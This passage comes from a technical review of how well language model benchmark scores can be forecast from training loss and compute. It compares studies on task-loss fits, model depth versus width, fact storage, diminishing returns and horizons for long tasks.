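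For CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the ladder's prediction had a large error in the loss but a fairly small one in the score, because the curve relating loss to score is flat. According to the published constants, an error of 0.01 in its task loss changes the score by at most half a percentage point. The same error changes the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short description continues, by up to 2.3 points. The ladder predicted HellaSwag's score well only because it predicted the task's loss to within 0.3%.

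On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the score at a given loss, so the errors added up. On Social IQa, the errors partly cancelled. A small final error therefore does not always mean that both steps worked.

The forecasts were off by 3.8 percentage points on average for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. On four benchmarks, including MMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, the errors for both models were about 2 points or less. These are good results for targets that used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. But when the group fitted the curves with only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

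The group also looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts would fail. They measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten saved copies of their largest ladder model and compared this with the error in the second step. Across ten benchmarks, including two they had left out of the main results as too noisy, the correlation was 0.82. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Across the other nine benchmarks, the correlation is only about 0.3. Noise is still a sensible warning sign, but these data don't show that it reliably ranks benchmarks by forecast error.

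### Averages and single tasks

It is much easier to forecast the average of many benchmarks than any one of them. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models on three web corpora, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They related the average error rate on 17 tasks to the loss on ordinary web text by

Err = ε − k e^(−γL)

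where ε, k and γ are constants to fit. The 20-token example is a special case with ε = k = 1 and γ = 20. They fitted the curve to six models per corpus and used it to predict the error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took 20 times as much compute as all six together. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the measured error rate:

| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
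|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

Averaging helps because forecasts that are too high for some tasks offset those too low for others. It also reduces the noise from tests with few questions. But the 0.05% error makes the method look more precise than it is. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six models out of the fit, the error on the same prediction rose to 10.6%.

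The choice of tasks probably helped too. The group began with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This is a reasonable way to avoid fitting noise, and they report that adding harder tasks such as MMLU did not invalidate their results. But the main forecast is therefore an average over abilities that small models already had, so it is little help in predicting abilities they lack.

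Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks individually. They found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score in only 18 (39%). In the other 28, the score got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or improved abruptly.

This is strong evidence against assuming that every task follows the same simple curve, but it doesn't show that only 39% of abilities can be forecast. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed S-shaped curves as irregular because these are hard to extrapolate, but Bhagia's and Ruan's groups made some accurate forecasts with such curves. The models in Lourie's study were also fairly small, and a small model may show no trend on a hard test because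 its scores are still at chance level.

Even so, Gadre's predictions for HellaSwag are far less accurate than Bhagia's. Part of the gap is due to the units. Bhagia's error of 1.2 percentage points is 1.4% of the model's accuracy but about 7% of its error rate, the measure Gadre's group used. The rest may come from the method, because Bhagia's group used the loss on HellaSwag's own answers and fitted an S-shaped curve to many more data points.

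### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty because the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, and that of the most probable wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats, but the model now chooses the wrong answer.

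Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied how much this matters, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions had a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed answers. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

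Larger models usually gave more probability to both the correct and the incorrect answers. This is expected, since incorrect answers are often plausible text, and better models give plausible text more probability. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by orders of magnitude. The group therefore suggests fitting a separate trend for every incorrect answer to every question, and leaves open whether such trends would extrapolate.

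They also argue that these variations don't cancel when averaged over questions, because accuracy depends on which answer has the highest probability. That is true in principle, but the study measured correlations on individual questions and did not test forecasts of a whole benchmark. In the ladder experiments, accuracy over thousands of questions did follow a single curve when plotted against task loss, even though task loss ignores the wrong answers. This is probably because the models shared an architecture and data mixture, so their probabilities for wrong answers changed in similar ways. A curve fitted to one model family may well be wrong for another.

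Bhagia and colleagues tried replacing task loss with a measure that compares the loss on the correct answer with the losses on all the options, including the wrong ones. When its true value was known, the new measure predicted accuracy slightly better, with an average error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. However, it was harder to forecast from model size and training data. On MMLU, the error in the predicted score of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.6 points to 9.0.

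The new measure also varies very little between weak and strong models. On PIQA, a two-choice test of practical knowledge, it is 0.69 nats for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that gets 83% right. This difference is only 0.04 nats, so a forecast has to be very accurate to be useful. The best intermediate measure has to follow the score closely and be predictable from scale, and these two aims can conflict.

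### Predicting scores directly from compute

One way to avoid passing errors from one step to the next is to leave out the loss altogether. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, fitted benchmark scores directly to training compute C with

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments, and tested them on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

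They chose the formula because it fitted, and say they have no account of the mechanism. For exact answers, though, the formula follows from the 20-token example. There −ln S is 20L, so if the loss on the answers falls as a power of compute and has no floor, the success rate matches their formula exactly. This doesn't explain why the formula also works for multiple choice, where a model can be right without giving the answer a high probability.

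The group fitted the formula to training runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The smallest error was 0.5 points, on the science test SciQ, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The group also tried the more flexible formula of Caballero and colleagues, with one change of slope. Its average error was slightly larger, at 2.5 points, though it was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

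On the same data, two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up over the two steps, and say that the two-step fits often matched the smaller models better but still extrapolated worse. On average across all benchmarks, however, the two-step curves fitted the smaller models less closely than the direct formula did, so the curves themselves may also have been a poor choice.

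Bhagia's group had reached the opposite conclusion about direct forecasts. When they merged their two steps into a single formula, the average error was above 30 points, according to their main text, although a more detailed comparison shows larger errors than the two-step method on only four of the eight benchmarks. They fitted the formula's seven constants to only 16 models. Krajewski's formula has two constants, which his group fitted using dozens of training budgets, but it applies only to models with 20 training tokens per parameter. A longer version with separate terms for parameters and tokens was off by 1.8 points on held-out runs. The two groups seem to disagree more about how many constants the data can support than about whether to use loss.

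The headline errors of these studies are hard to compare, because the forecasts differ in what they predict and how far they reach:

| Study | Forecast | Compute of the target relative to the largest fitted run | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | 24 times | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight separate tasks | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
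| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve separate tasks | Up to 6.7 times | 1.5 to 2.0 points |

Krajewski's errors are about half the size of Bhagia's, but he extrapolates over a much shorter distance. His group's direct comparison is better evidence for leaving the loss out of the forecast, but it covers only that shorter distance. All three forecasts at least extrapolate beyond the largest fitted run.

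Direct forecasts have the same limitation as the others. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such results are noisy. They conclude that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Someone who has only models trained with less compute than that can't use the formula to predict when progress will begin.

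### Changing the data or the model family

Most of the successful forecasts apply to larger versions of the same model, with the same architecture and training data. The relation between loss and score can change when the architecture or the data changes.

Lourie and colleagues show that even the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. They compared Gadre's models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama, a broader corpus. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve of HellaSwag score against loss. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better, scoring higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

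This reversal happens because a model trained on little code will predict code badly, however well it predicts everyday English. Its HellaSwag score is then higher than its loss on code would suggest. The reversal is a serious problem for anyone using loss to choose between training corpora, but it matters less when the corpus and validation text stay the same and only the model grows.

Details of the test can change the trend as well. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another project on ten tasks that both used. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as loss changed in Gadre's models but followed a clean trend in the other project, which gave the models more answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other project showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend did appear across the wider range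 in Gadre's models.

The training data can also determine whether a model scores above chance on a benchmark, and so whether there is any improvement to forecast. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with models trained only on C4, their formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but the models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. Adding more of the relevant data may therefore raise a score sharply, in a way that any forecast based on the old mixture would have missed.

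The most successful attempt to cover many model families at once starts from benchmark scores rather than loss. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, and found that three measures of ability, each combining the benchmark scores, explained about 97% of the variation. The first, close to a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% on its own. Within a family, this general measure rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but the same compute produced different levels of ability in different families. They then used the three measures to predict scores on other tests.

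Predictions from these measures were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone, as one would expect if families differ in efficiency. The group fitted their curves to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the other 30. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. Finally, they used only models that scored well below GPT-4 to predict how it would do on tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

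This success is partly due to the group predicting GPT-4's score on one test from its scores on several others, which required a finished model. That method is useful for learning how abilities go together, or for estimating a score that would be expensive to measure. To forecast the scores of an untrained model, a researcher would first have to predict the three measures from compute, using earlier models of the same family. A family with a new architecture or new data may not have any earlier models.

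## Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

Forecasting a model's score from its loss assumes that it doesn't matter how the model reached that loss. A developer can widen a model, add layers or train on more text to lower the loss by 0.01 nats, and a curve from loss to score predicts the same improvement in each case.

Models with equal loss may have unequal abilities, mainly because loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens test any particular ability. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text depend on a step of reasoning. One model assigns each of these tokens a probability of 37% (a loss of 1 nat), and another assigns 82% (0.2 nats). This difference changes the average loss by only 0.008 nats. The first model can match the second's average loss by doing about 0.008 nats better on each of the remaining tokens.

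### Weighting tokens by what they test

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tried to correct for this by giving each token its own weight. They replaced the average loss with

C = −(1/n) Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, wᵢ is the weight of that token and n is the number of characters in the text. If every weight is 1, C is the ordinary loss per character. A small language model with an added linear layer produced the weights. For each benchmark, the group adjusted this layer until an S-shaped curve based on C matched the scores of a set of models as closely as possible.

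They fitted the weights to small models from several open families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and then predicted the scores of about ten larger models with 20 to 72 billion parameters. The text consisted of 550 examples related to the benchmarks. The table converts the published squared errors into typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average loss | Loss on correct answers only |
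|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting cut the error by 63% to 80% on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was HellaSwag, perhaps because it tests choosing how an everyday description continues, which is close to what average loss already measures. The loss on correct answers was the worst predictor, although Bhagia and colleagues had forecast well with it within one model family. Ge and colleagues attribute its poor performance to differences in training data between families.

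These gains are large, but they come partly from the flexibility of the linear layer, which probably has about 2,000 adjustable numbers, many more than there were models to fit. On MMLU, the typical error was only 0.5 points for the models in the fit, so the weights partly fitted noise. About half the models were chat versions, and fine-tuning for chat can raise the loss on ordinary text without lowering scores, which would make plain loss look like a worse predictor than it is. The predictions also used the larger models' own token losses. Forecasting the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet would require first predicting its weighted loss, which may have a different width exponent.

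### Depth and reasoning

If depth helps more with tokens that test reasoning than with other tokens, a deep model and a wide one could have the same loss but different abilities. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, gave early evidence for this from more than 200 transformer configurations. They used the T5 design, in which an encoder reads the text and a decoder writes the output. They trained the models to fill in missing passages and then fine-tuned them on tests of language understanding. Loss depended mainly on parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but scores after fine-tuning also depended on shape. The table pairs some of their standard models with deeper alternatives, and gives the number of layers in the encoder, which is the same as in the decoder.

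| Model | Width | Layers | Feed-forward size | Parameters | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 223 million | 1.752 | 69.8 |
| Small, deepened | 512 | 24 | 2,048 | 193 million | 1.783 | 71.1 |
| XL | 1,024 | 24 | 16,384 | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 78.0 |
| Large, deepened | 1,024 | 36 | 4,096 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 79.3 |
| XXL | 1,024 | 24 | 65,536 | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 79.2 |
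| XL, deepened | 1,024 | 32 | 16,384 | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 79.9 |

In each pair, the deeper model scored higher on the test even though it had a higher loss, meaning it predicted text worse. Loss was therefore not matched, but the mismatch if anything makes the result more striking. The scores differ by only about a point, though, and chance variation in fine-tuning could account for some of that.

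The comparisons are also weaker evidence about width than they seem, because only the first pair trades width for depth. The XL and XXL models are as wide as the deepened models they are compared with, and get their extra parameters from larger feed-forward blocks or more attention heads. A similar trade at the next size up, from a width of 1,024 with 24 layers to a width of 768 with 36, left the average score over all the tests unchanged.

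Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger effect of depth in synthetic arithmetic. Each of their problems describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, with the sentences in random order. The model has to find the quantities needed for the answer and calculate them in an order the dependencies allow. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the individual calculations stay easy. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on problems with up to 15 or 21 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23 or 32, respectively. The table gives the average accuracy over all test sets. The larger models have about twice as many parameters as the smaller ones.

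| Layers | Width, smaller model | Accuracy | Width, larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

These models allow a fairly direct comparison of width and depth. At a width of 1,344, going from 4 to 8 layers raised accuracy from 72.2% to 91.3%. Widening the models by about 40% at a fixed depth changed accuracy by −3.6 to +2.5 points. The difference between deep and wide models was largest on long problems. On problems with 32 operations and the question at the end, the 4-layer model with a width of 1,920 solved 27%, while the 20-layer model with a width of 576 solved 87% with less than half the parameters.

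Ye and colleagues did not match the models' loss, and they trained only on these problems, so the deeper models may well have had lower loss too. The result is still relevant to models with equal loss because mathematical reasoning is a tiny part of ordinary text, so, as the group points out, a difference this large could be invisible in a language model's overall loss.

They also looked for a mechanism by using simple classifiers to test whether the vectors in each layer revealed which quantities the model would need. Vectors in earlier layers revealed quantities close to the question, and those in later layers revealed quantities several steps away. This suggests that the model plans its solution over successive layers, though one layer may perform more than one step. They expect the model not to need this depth if its training solutions write out the planning. Most of the improvement came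 between 4 and 8 layers, whereas the large models compared earlier have at least 43. The experiment is therefore good evidence that too little depth can limit reasoning, but weak evidence about the difference between 60 layers and 90.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested depth in ordinary language models by running the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Their standard model had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters, and they trained all the models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. They tested recall of facts, mathematical word problems, and what they call reasoning primitives, such as following a chain of variable assignments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with perplexity converted to loss:

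| Model | Layers applied | Loss | Recall of facts | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 24 | 2.00 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 12 | 2.10 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 24 | 2.07 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 24 | 2.17 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers, trained to resemble a loop | 24 | 2.00 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

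Although its loss was 0.07 nats higher, the 12-layer model that ran twice did better than the standard 24-layer model on both kinds of reasoning. It recalled fewer facts. To compare models at equal loss, the group plotted scores against loss for copies saved during training. At the same loss, looped and ordinary 12-layer models scored almost the same on facts, but the looped models scored higher on word problems and on questions about a given passage.

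The model in the last row of the table matches the standard one even more closely. It had the same architecture, size and data, but its training included an added term that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The two models' losses differed by less than 0.003 nats, yet the new model scored 7 points higher on word problems and nearly 10 points higher on reasoning primitives.

The size of the difference is less certain, because this was the best of five versions. The others gained between 1.7 and 3.5 points on word problems, and one scored 5 points below the standard model on reasoning primitives. Every model in these comparisons had the same width, so the study measured a benefit of depth beyond its effect on loss but did not test the effect of width.

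### Facts and parameter count

A model's shape seems to matter very little for storing facts. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people. Each person's details, such as birthday, university and employer, amounted to 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They estimated how much a model had stored from its loss on the names and details alone, because average loss also includes many connecting phrases that contain no facts.

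Models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. This held for all combinations of width and depth, except that single-layer models stored slightly less. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Their estimate measures memorisation rather than usable facts, but it also implies that capacity is proportional to parameter count.

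This helps answer whether a nat removed by width is worth the same as one removed by depth or data. The smallest model in the earlier worked case has a width of 2,048, 32 layers and 1.6 billion parameters. Lowering its loss by 0.01 nats takes about 5% more width, 11% more layers or 12% more training tokens. The extra width and the extra layers would each add about 11% to the parameter count, which is room for another 0.35 billion bits of facts if 2 bits per parameter still holds at this size. The two increases are equal because this model has the best shape under Liu and Gore's formula, where a parameter lowers the loss by the same amount whether it goes into width or depth. In a model that is already too wide, widening takes more parameters per nat than adding layers, so it adds more room for facts.

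Extra training tokens don't increase how much a model can store, but they can bring it closer to that limit if they repeat facts it has seen too rarely. When seven eighths of the training tokens came from unrelated junk text, however, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about a twentieth as much from facts presented 100 times as they did without the junk.

For a model near the best shape, then, lowering the loss slightly by adding width should add about as much factual capacity as lowering it by the same amount by adding depth. Depth also gives the model more steps before it produces each token, which may help with reasoning it doesn't write out.

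### Differences in training

Models can also reach the same loss through different training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied the extreme case in which every model's loss is close to the floor. They trained models to predict masked tokens in simplified text generated from known rules, which let them calculate the floor exactly. To measure ability, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors to recover hidden properties of a sentence, such as its grammatical structure, or to perform a standard language task.

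At nearly the same loss, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points higher, depending on the text. Scores also kept rising after the loss stopped falling. The group then trained one model with an extra objective designed to damage its internal vectors without affecting its predictions. This model's loss was 3.206 nats, compared with 3.204 for a normal model of the same design, but its accuracy on one task was 83.1%, compared with 89.9% for the normal model. A lookup table of the true probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss, reached only 71.2%.

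Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute the differences in ability to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Flatter models did better, and models were flatter when they were larger or trained for longer.

These results apply to fine-tuning and to classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, but not directly to benchmarks that score the model's own answers. Models exactly at the loss floor assign identical probabilities to text of the kind they trained on, so they would answer questions in that text identically. Real language models are well above the floor, where two models can have the same average loss and still make different predictions. The equal-loss models in Saunshi's experiments differ in this way.

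*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that very long pre-training made several language models, of different sizes and architectures, harder to fine-tune and more sensitive to small changes in their weights. Its theoretical analysis implies that the damage is worst when the new task differs greatly from the original training. The paper did not compare models at equal loss, since longer training normally lowers loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues found the opposite effect on sensitivity, but they used small models trained on simplified text to close to the lowest achievable loss. For ordinary language models, this makes a small model with very long training a risky substitute for a larger one with the same loss, at least if the developer plans to fine-tune it.

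The training data probably matter most. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on web text, code and mathematics from the same sources, mixed in different proportions. With the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the pre-training data determined how loss on one body of text relates to loss on others and on benchmark tasks, while model size, tokenizer and training settings usually had little effect.

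### When equal loss does mean similar ability

The finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is also the best evidence for trusting loss, provided the data stay the same. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a network that carries a running summary of the text, generally had little effect on the relation between loss on ordinary text and loss on a task. If that relation is the same at every size, models of different sizes with equal loss on ordinary text should tend to perform alike on the task.

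Results from models trained with a single recipe support this. For example, Bhagia's models of different sizes followed the same curve from task loss to score. In Saunshi's experiments, loss predicted fact recall about equally well with and without looping.

This seems to conflict with the effects of depth that Ye and Saunshi found because the studies measured different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared losses, which can change little when a model gains a specific skill, whereas Ye and Saunshi measured accuracy on tasks chosen to need several steps. Ye and Saunshi also varied depth far more than a developer usually would within one model family. Tay and colleagues accept that a very large model will usually beat a tiny one whatever its shape, and claim only that loss can mislead someone choosing between models of similar size.

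Equal loss is a reasonable guide to equal ability when the models share a data mixture and a design, when depth and width grow together, and when the test resembles tasks that smaller models trained the same way have already learned. It is less reliable when a developer changes the data or the model's shape, when the task needs many steps that the model doesn't write out, or when the final score depends on fine-tuning.

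### Forecasting from width alone

If a model family keeps to one recipe, width can serve as a proxy for everything that grows with it. A forecaster who fits a curve to its smaller models is then measuring how loss falls under the whole recipe, including the benefit of increasing depth.

A forecast based on width alone fails when depth changes independently. It would predict no improvement between Kimi K2 and K3, which differ in depth but not in stated width. It would also have missed the 19-point gain in Ye's experiment from doubling the depth at a width of 1,344. If a developer widens a model without adding layers, the loss forecast may be accurate, but a score curve from a family in which depth also grew could overestimate the wider model's progress on multi-step problems. The curve would not necessarily overestimate the model's knowledge of facts, because the added parameters can store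 more of them.

It is unclear how large these errors would be in current models. Models that write out their reasoning may depend less on depth, since each token they write gives them another pass through all their layers. Reinforcement learning after pre-training can also change scores without any change in width.

The saved copies of the Gemstones models could provide a more direct test. Researchers could select copies of wide and deep models with equal loss and compare their scores on facts and multi-step problems. They could test the effect of training length in the same way, by comparing early copies of large models with late copies of small ones. The models have at most 2 billion parameters and may score too close to chance on difficult reasoning tests, so the problems would have to be simple, like the chains of variable assignments that Saunshi and colleagues used.

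## Forecasts of capability built on loss

Width alone is a poor guide to ability, but several well-known arguments about the future of AI start from how quickly loss falls as developers add compute. Some writers conclude that further progress will become too expensive. Others reply that small reductions in loss let models finish much longer tasks. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, have tried to calculate from loss how much compute would be enough to automate scientific research.

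### Diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the pessimistic case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as the 0.050 power of compute, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) compare this with scientific simulation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as much computation. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous for language models, the same reduction takes 10 billion times as much.

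To get from these figures to a slowdown in AI, one needs four premises:

1. Loss falls as a small power of compute.
2. Each equal cut in loss therefore costs a larger multiple of compute than the one before.
3. Usefulness rises only in proportion to the fall in loss.
4. Compute can't grow fast enough to make up for this.

The figure of 10 billion can't apply to a real language model, because the formula behind it doesn't include a minimum loss above zero. If a model has a loss of 2.5 nats and the minimum is 1.8, no amount of compute will bring the loss down to 0.25. Coveney and Succi warn that loss is only a "pseudo-metric", since zero loss may not be a sensible target, but they keep the calculation.

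Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, respond to this objection, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues. They add a floor to the formula and give the rest of the loss an exponent of 1/3, but argue that large models still have a small effective exponent because the total loss curve flattens once the floor makes up most of the loss. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the size term equals the floor at about 9 million parameters, so they are right that every modern model is well past that point.

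But that slope measures percentage changes in the total loss, most of which is not the model's error. The reducible loss still falls with a parameter exponent of about 0.35. Succi and colleagues also appeal to Sharma and Kaplan's theory, which sets the exponent at 4/d for data of dimension d. They put d at around 100 for language, which gives 0.04, and argue that data with abrupt changes would lower the exponent further. An exponent of 0.35 would need a d of about 11. Their estimate of d therefore matches only the exponents that researchers get when they leave out the floor.

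Diminishing returns survive the correction in a milder form. Suppose the reducible loss falls as the 1/6 power of compute, as it does with the exponents that Liu and Gore propose. Equal cuts then cost:

| Cut in reducible loss (nats) | Compute needed, relative to the start of the step |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 3.0 times |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 3.8 times |
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 5.6 times |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 11 times |
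| 0.2 to 0.1 | 64 times |

The whole series takes about 47,000 times the compute. Whether that is too much depends on how fast compute grows. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that each year training compute was growing fourfold and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together these are equivalent to 12 times the compute per year, which would lower reducible loss by about 34%. Starting from 0.6 nats, reducible loss would be 0.40 after one year, 0.26 after two and 0.17 after three. The yearly drop in nats would therefore shrink even if compute kept growing at the same rate.

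The premise about usefulness is much harder to defend. Ord accepts that financial returns may grow far faster than technical measures of quality, and that a rich company might reach very valuable abilities before it runs out of money. He also allows that models might become good enough to find better algorithms themselves. He concludes that AI progress has been impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used. That is compatible with continued rapid progress for as long as someone will pay for it.

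### Long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small improvements matter more when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

H = ln s / ln p

A model's horizon is the number of steps it can complete half the time. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.9% extends the horizon to 693.

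Scores on a test of single steps can therefore seem to level off while the horizon grows steadily. If the horizon starts at one step and doubles every year, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so the yearly gains shrink from 21 points to 4. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes the same point with an analogy to chip factories, where a chip goes through hundreds or thousands of steps in sequence. Over 1,000 steps, 99.9% reliability per step gives a 37% chance that every step succeeds, and 99.99% gives 90%.

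The formula has a simple relation to loss. As with the 20-token answers above, p is e^(−nR) for a step of n tokens with a loss of R nats each, so the 50% horizon is

H = 0.69/(nR)

and halving the loss doubles it. If R fell in inverse proportion to width, the horizon would grow in proportion to width.

Even with compounding, longer tasks take much more compute. If R falls as the 1/6 power of compute, the horizon grows only as the 1/6 power, so doubling it takes 64 times the compute. Compounding shows that the benefits of lower loss don't fade away, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to lower the loss. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a doubling of task length is worth.

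### Errors that depend on one another

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as a simplification, and tested its assumptions with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they used had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

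All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Its accuracy must have fallen along the way, because a constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% per turn to produce that result, well below its near-perfect start.

To find out why, the group rewrote the models' earlier answers in the conversation. When all of those answers were correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the group inserted, the worse the models did. One mistake therefore makes the next more likely, so errors are not independent and the horizon is shorter. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

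The group also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, those figures correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that a short test would hardly detect. These counts are weak evidence of how well a model would do real work, because a model can in principle add the numbers in parallel, and the task involves none of the choices that people face in a long project.

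Other departures from the formula make the horizon longer. Suppose a model has 99% step accuracy but corrects 90% of its mistakes. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Training a model to check its work could therefore lengthen the horizon tenfold without lowering the error rate on individual steps.

Differences in difficulty between tasks also matter. If a model never fails on half of all tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 99%. The formula predicts that it will complete fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks, but it will complete about half. A reader commenting on the Interconnects article lists three possible causes of a 1% error rate: random slips, a variety of hard steps, and one missing skill that many tasks need. More compute should reduce random slips, but it may not supply a missing skill that a little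 targeted training would. Two models with the same average accuracy could therefore have very different prospects for improvement.

### The Direct Approach

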